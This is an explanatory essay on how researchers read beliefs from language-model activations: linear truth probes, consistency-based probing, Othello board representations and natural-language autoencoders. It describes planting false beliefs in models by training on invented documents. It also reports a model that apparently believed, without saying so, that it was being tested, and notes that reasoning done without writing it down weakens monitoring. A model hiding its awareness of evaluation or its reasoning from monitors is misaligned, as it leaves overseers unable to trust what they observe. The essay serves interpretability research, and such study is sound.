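For each token in a sentence, every layer of a model computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on many sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Penguins can fly", save the activations at the last token of each, and label them by whether the sentence is true or false. The probe receives the activations and labels but never the sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

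The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

total = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are weights and *b* is a constant. In a toy model with two activations, the weights might be 1 and −0.5, and *b* might be 0. A sentence with activations 2 and 1 then has a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while one with activations −1 and 1 has a total of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. This kind of probe is linear, and its weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the probe works, true sentences lie towards one end of that direction and false ones towards the other.

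The labels are the researchers' own opinions, but a few mistakes among them would matter little. A worse problem is that researchers must use sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the true sentences in such a list also tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting any of these three properties. We could tell which one it detects only by testing it on disputed questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, and those are the questions where we would most like to know what the model thinks.

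Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

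Later work suggests why. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that sufficiently large models do separate true from false statements along a line, and that this carries over to new sets of sentences. Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two directions, one for truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Writing +1 for one end of each direction and −1 for the other gives this pattern:

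| Sentence | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot separate the two directions and may rely on both. Their sum would then classify affirmative sentences perfectly but negated ones with roughly chance accuracy. This error came from the researchers' choice of sentences and was exposed when better ones were used.

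### Replacing labels with consistency

Labels are least reliable where the people writing them are wrong or don't know the answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that because a statement and its negation can't both be true, truth has a structure that few other things inside a model would share.

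Their method starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions. The easiest difference to detect between them is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, using a loss, which is a penalty that training makes as small as possible:

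loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0. Here are some examples:

| *p*(yes) and *p*(no) | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
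| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first part, a probe could avoid any penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, and with only the second, by labeling everything false.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one test, the researchers put a series of wrong answers before each question to mislead the model UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. We would expect this result if the model still represented the correct answers internally but had stopped giving them.

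The method still depends on information from outside the model. A probe that labels every truth false and every falsehood true has the same loss as one that labels everything correctly, just as the clean-hay and dirty-hay interpretations of Nell fitted the same behaviour. Burns and colleagues chose the labelling with the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some of the answers. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which labelling is right, a test almost the same as the one Quine's linguist used. A correct probe should label "p and q" true only when it labels both parts true, while a reversed probe will treat "and" like "or" and label it true when it labels at least one part true.

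### Other features that pass

A probe can also have no loss at all while detecting something unrelated to truth. In this table, each pair of numbers gives *p*(yes) and *p*(no):

| Question | Truth | What people on Nell's island think | Whether the question begins with "Are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are bats blind? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are bats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
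| Is snow green? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this works for every way of dividing questions into two groups. Their theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. The probe that training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and they tested this by making other things prominent.

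Farquhar and colleagues asked a model called Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance level. Many of them instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes' outputs matched her opinion rather than whether the review was positive. The researchers admit that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt. In a third experiment, Alice never stated a view on the example being tested, but earlier examples had shown that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes' outputs matched the wrong answers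 she would have given about companies, though these probes did well on other topics.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair the method, identifies the assumption behind these failures. Burns and colleagues removed the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions and assumed that the next most prominent was knowledge, but it may be something else.

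More rules of logic would rule out the banana feature but probably not Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect a good predictor of internet text to represent what many people believe, including political groups, famous people and the superstitious. Each of these sets of beliefs may be about as coherent as the model's own. Davidson's principle of coherence helps an interpreter make sense of a speaker once she knows who is speaking, but she can't use it to work out which of several coherent points of view belongs to the model. Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments, but as Farquhar and colleagues observe, those labels record what the researchers know, and nobody has a settled procedure for labelling what the model knows.

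### Four tests for a belief

Since neither labels nor consistency is enough, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a state inside a model to count as belief-like. All four are matters of degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | What the interpreter supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | A list of truths, and a view of what the model should know |
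| Coherence | Readings are nearly consistent, survive rewording and extend to combinations of sentences | Rules of logic and probability, and judgements of sameness of meaning |
| Uniformity | The same readout works for cities, numbers and people | A range of subjects, and a limit on how complicated the readout can be |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | An idea of what a believer would do |

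Accuracy and coherence restate the two halves of Davidson's principle of charity, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge the connection. Like Davidson, they apply accuracy first to plain matters of fact. But unlike him, they require accuracy because they want beliefs to explain why a model succeeds, and true beliefs lead to success. If a model's poor representations of truth made no difference to its performance, they would see no point in calling those representations beliefs.

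They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. They rejected this because it is hard to say what a model trained on most of the internet ought to have concluded. They allow that reasonableness might be the better test for a model trained only on carefully chosen falsehoods. Such a model would be in Nell's position, and under a strict accuracy requirement, its best-supported opinions would be evidence against its having beliefs.

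Uniformity has less to do with charity. It makes a representation useful to us because we can then apply a probe to subjects where we don't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model would still have beliefs in some sense if it tracked truth about cities in one way and about plants in another. They mention some weak evidence that models do something like this, since Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. Better tools could make a scattered representation look uniform, so a model may fail this test because of the limits of our current tools.

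Outputs and labels alone can't show whether a model meets the use criterion, so researchers test it by changing the activations. For example, they can ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, push its activations towards the false end of the direction, and check whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, the probe may have found information that the model never uses. The interpreter still has to say which change would be appropriate. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine making a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that suggests it was relying on the representation, but only because a sensible adviser who no longer trusted umbrellas would recommend something else. They add that true beliefs are as helpful for deceiving people as for informing them, so the right prediction also depends on the model's goals.

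### Black and white, or mine and yours

The clearest case of researchers projecting a concept onto a model, and then correcting it, involves the game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to continue Othello games, using 20 million random but legal games. They gave it each game only as a list of moves, such as "E3", without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It did almost as well on the full range of games when they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, so it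 hadn't just memorised them.

The researchers tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little less often than probes on an untrained model. More complicated probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board in a form that no simple readout could recover.

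Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of black and white. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes on the same model rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

The arithmetic explains the difference. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then +1 means black and −1 means white in this formula:

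colour = (mine or yours) × (whose turn it is)

A linear probe can add these two facts but can't multiply them, so it can't work out the colour. It can still detect whether a square is empty. If about half the squares are empty and the probe guesses the colours of the rest, it will be right about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time, which is roughly what happened. The more complicated probes could do the multiplication.

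In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious categories. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. People see black and white discs on the board, so researchers used those categories. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

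Neither high accuracy nor the ability to control the model was enough to reveal the mistake. The complicated probes for black and white were also nearly always right. To test control, both teams changed the activations so that their probes would report a different disc on a square, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors with unchanged activations, 0.12 after changes made with the complicated probes, and 0.10 after adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction. The evidence for the new labels was that they made the readout much simpler and matched other parts of the model. For example, some components attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

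Someone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description of the board into the other, so the model's moves alone give an interpreter no reason to prefer one. The activations do give a reason, because one description can be read from them more simply. This partly answers Quine, who thought that choosing between rival ways of dividing up the world was a matter of the translator's convenience. But the reason is only as good as the preference for simple readouts. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a complicated representation of distance or a simple representation of distance squared, and the second may be more natural if the model is calculating gravity.

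The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that the model represented which discs had just changed colour. Late in the game, it often computed the legal moves before it had represented the whole board correctly. Changing its representation of the board still changed its moves, so it was using that representation, but probably alongside some shortcut. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the probing with seven language models and again found that they learned the layout of the board.

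Othello is an unusually favourable case because the researchers knew the rules, could calculate the true state of every square, and had only a few sensible sets of labels to try. If a model divides animals into those that need light and those that don't, a probe for "blind" might work fairly well, and researchers might never think to try "needs light" instead.

### Planting a false belief

When a probe indicates that a model believes something true, the result could be due to the researchers' labels. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by giving models specific false beliefs. The researchers knew these were false, so a matching result couldn't reflect their own beliefs.

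The researchers tried three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B believe each of 24 falsehoods, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They stated the falsehood in the prompt, edited the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, in which the falsehood was true. They then looked for three signs of belief: whether the model applied the claim to other problems, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for facts it had learned in the ordinary way.

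The model trained on the cake documents did more than repeat the temperature. Slocum and colleagues asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models trained on documents usually answered such questions as though the planted claim were true. They also defended the claim when another model argued against it for four turns. Editing the model directly worked poorly in all these tests. Prompting worked well until someone challenged the model, which then often gave up the claim.

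Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted claims. After either prompting or training on documents, the probes usually classified the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. This is good evidence that truth probes can track a model's view of a claim even when that view is wrong. But the probes gave the same result for models that held on to the claim and models that dropped it, so they can't be a complete test of belief.

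A stricter test gave the opposite result. The researchers planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate the false claims from the true ones. These probes picked out most of the planted falsehoods, though not the most plausible, such as an invented event after the model's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the model disbelieves the false claims. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probes may have detected that instead.

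Researchers also have to choose what counts as a deep belief. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of one, but a reasonable person who heard strong evidence that she was wrong about cakes would change her mind, so by this measure a dogmatist believes more deeply than a scientist. Their scoring also left out answers that fitted neither the true claim nor the false one, which makes a model look more decided than it may be. Some models passed one test and failed another. One that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage.

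*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents whose claims also appeared in a tagged list in the prompt, so that it would learn to treat such lists as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the claims under repeated challenge more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

### Turning activations into English

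A probe can detect only what its designer chose to look for, but newer methods are more open-ended. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, re-encodes a model's activations using many units, few of which are active at once. Chalmers describes a version for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which around 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. But the unit also responded to other bridges, and Claude itself supplied many of the interpretations of the units. Most units seem to correspond at best to concepts, so a list of the active ones wouldn't separate the model's beliefs from its goals.

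Other methods produce words directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version was better at revealing the steps in a model's reasoning, partly because it discards sources of noise and filters out spurious words. But an interpreter who filtered out every word that made no sense to her would make the model look more sensible than it was.

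Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and described activations in whole passages of English. They trained one copy of a language model to write the description and a second copy to rebuild the activations from it, rewarding the pair for accurate rebuilding. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and report cases in which the model "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it.

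Quine's translation problem returns here in a new form. Let *V*(*x*) be the description that the first copy gives of activations *x*, and let *R* be the second copy's way of turning a description back into activations. Now imagine that the first copy always wrote "rabbit" where it would have written "bat", and vice versa, and that the second copy undid the swap before starting work. Calling the swap *s*:

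*R*(*s*(*s*(*V*(*x*)))) = *R*(*V*(*x*))

If one copy swapped "bat" and "rabbit" and the other swapped them back, the pair would rebuild the activations just as well, even though every description of a bat would mention a rabbit. Good rebuilding therefore doesn't guarantee a good translation. Such a swap is unlikely in practice because both copies start out using "bat" as the original model does, whereas Quine's linguist starts without knowing the speaker's language. But if the original model groups things in an unusual way, its copies may describe those groups in ordinary English words that hide the difference.

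Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. They checked their main findings in other ways, such as by varying the prompt. Those checks are essential for a claim about what Claude believed, because a description that mentions a test could come from a belief that one is taking place, a passing suspicion, or a prediction about what a character would think.

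Anthropic, Claude's developer, now uses such tools to watch for problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that its researchers had found it difficult to account for everything in a model and had shifted to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text was proving tractable and had become the basis of monitors for models in use, but it was not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The researchers made this change partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may reveal less.

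### A log of thoughts

Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists everything a model believes, wants and intends as it works. For a model playing chess, the log might begin with the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move. A better log would also record the reasons connecting these entries.

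The aim resembles Lewis's project of deriving a person's attitudes from all the physical facts, but researchers can obtain nearly all the relevant facts about a model's computations. A complete list of a model's beliefs is still impossible if believing something means also believing its endless trivial consequences, so the log would have to include only thoughts active at the time. Chalmers thinks that what a state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings, in which case the log would need information from outside the model.

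Chalmers groups theories of what an inner state represents by whether they look mainly at the state's causes or its effects. Probes provide evidence about causes, while experiments that change activations provide evidence about effects. Either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. In one well-known experiment, researchers edited a model so that it said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to visit it. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person with that belief would. Chalmers also notes that current methods deal mostly with belief-like states, and that a probe for truth can't easily be turned into a probe for goals. He expects the whole project to take decades.

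Friedman and Duede doubt that inner states can provide the labels such a log needs. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. People accept a claim when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. When Nell picks up an injured bat, she wears gloves and acts as though it has a disease, but if asked to bet, she would say it was probably healthy. Her acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas her belief should change only with the evidence.

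A state of acceptance could pass all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests, because it guides action, can be accurate, has to fit with other things the person accepts, and can arise on any topic. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers must observe a system in many situations to tell acceptance from belief, changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same and then doing the reverse. They also argue that a single reading can't reveal fragmented beliefs, because it can't show that the system would answer differently in another context.

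The results with planted facts support them. A probe gave similar results for models that kept a false claim when challenged and models that dropped it, and only the challenge revealed the difference. The model that used the wrong law of gravity in its calculations rejected that law in a passage. It might have accepted the law for the sake of the problem, or it might have had conflicting beliefs.

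But their argument is weaker against researchers who take probe readings in many contexts. Sturgeon and colleagues did this with role-play, where it would have been harder to tell from the model's changing statements alone whether a role had altered its beliefs. Friedman and Duede would also keep probes, and propose combining them with wider tests of behaviour. Those tests rely on assumptions too. A researcher might warn a model that a patient could die, intending to raise the stakes, but the model may treat the warning as evidence that the patient is seriously ill.

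A researcher could use both approaches on the storytelling model. Suppose that while the model writes about the cave, its log contains the claim that bats are blind. The entry could be a judgement or a supposition made for the story. The researcher could interrupt to ask whether a lamp would keep real bats out of a barn, and check both the answer and the log. If the entry disappears and the model recommends the lamp, the entry was probably a supposition. If the entry stays and the model's answer is that a lamp would be useless because bats can't see it, the researcher has a much better reason to call the entry a belief.
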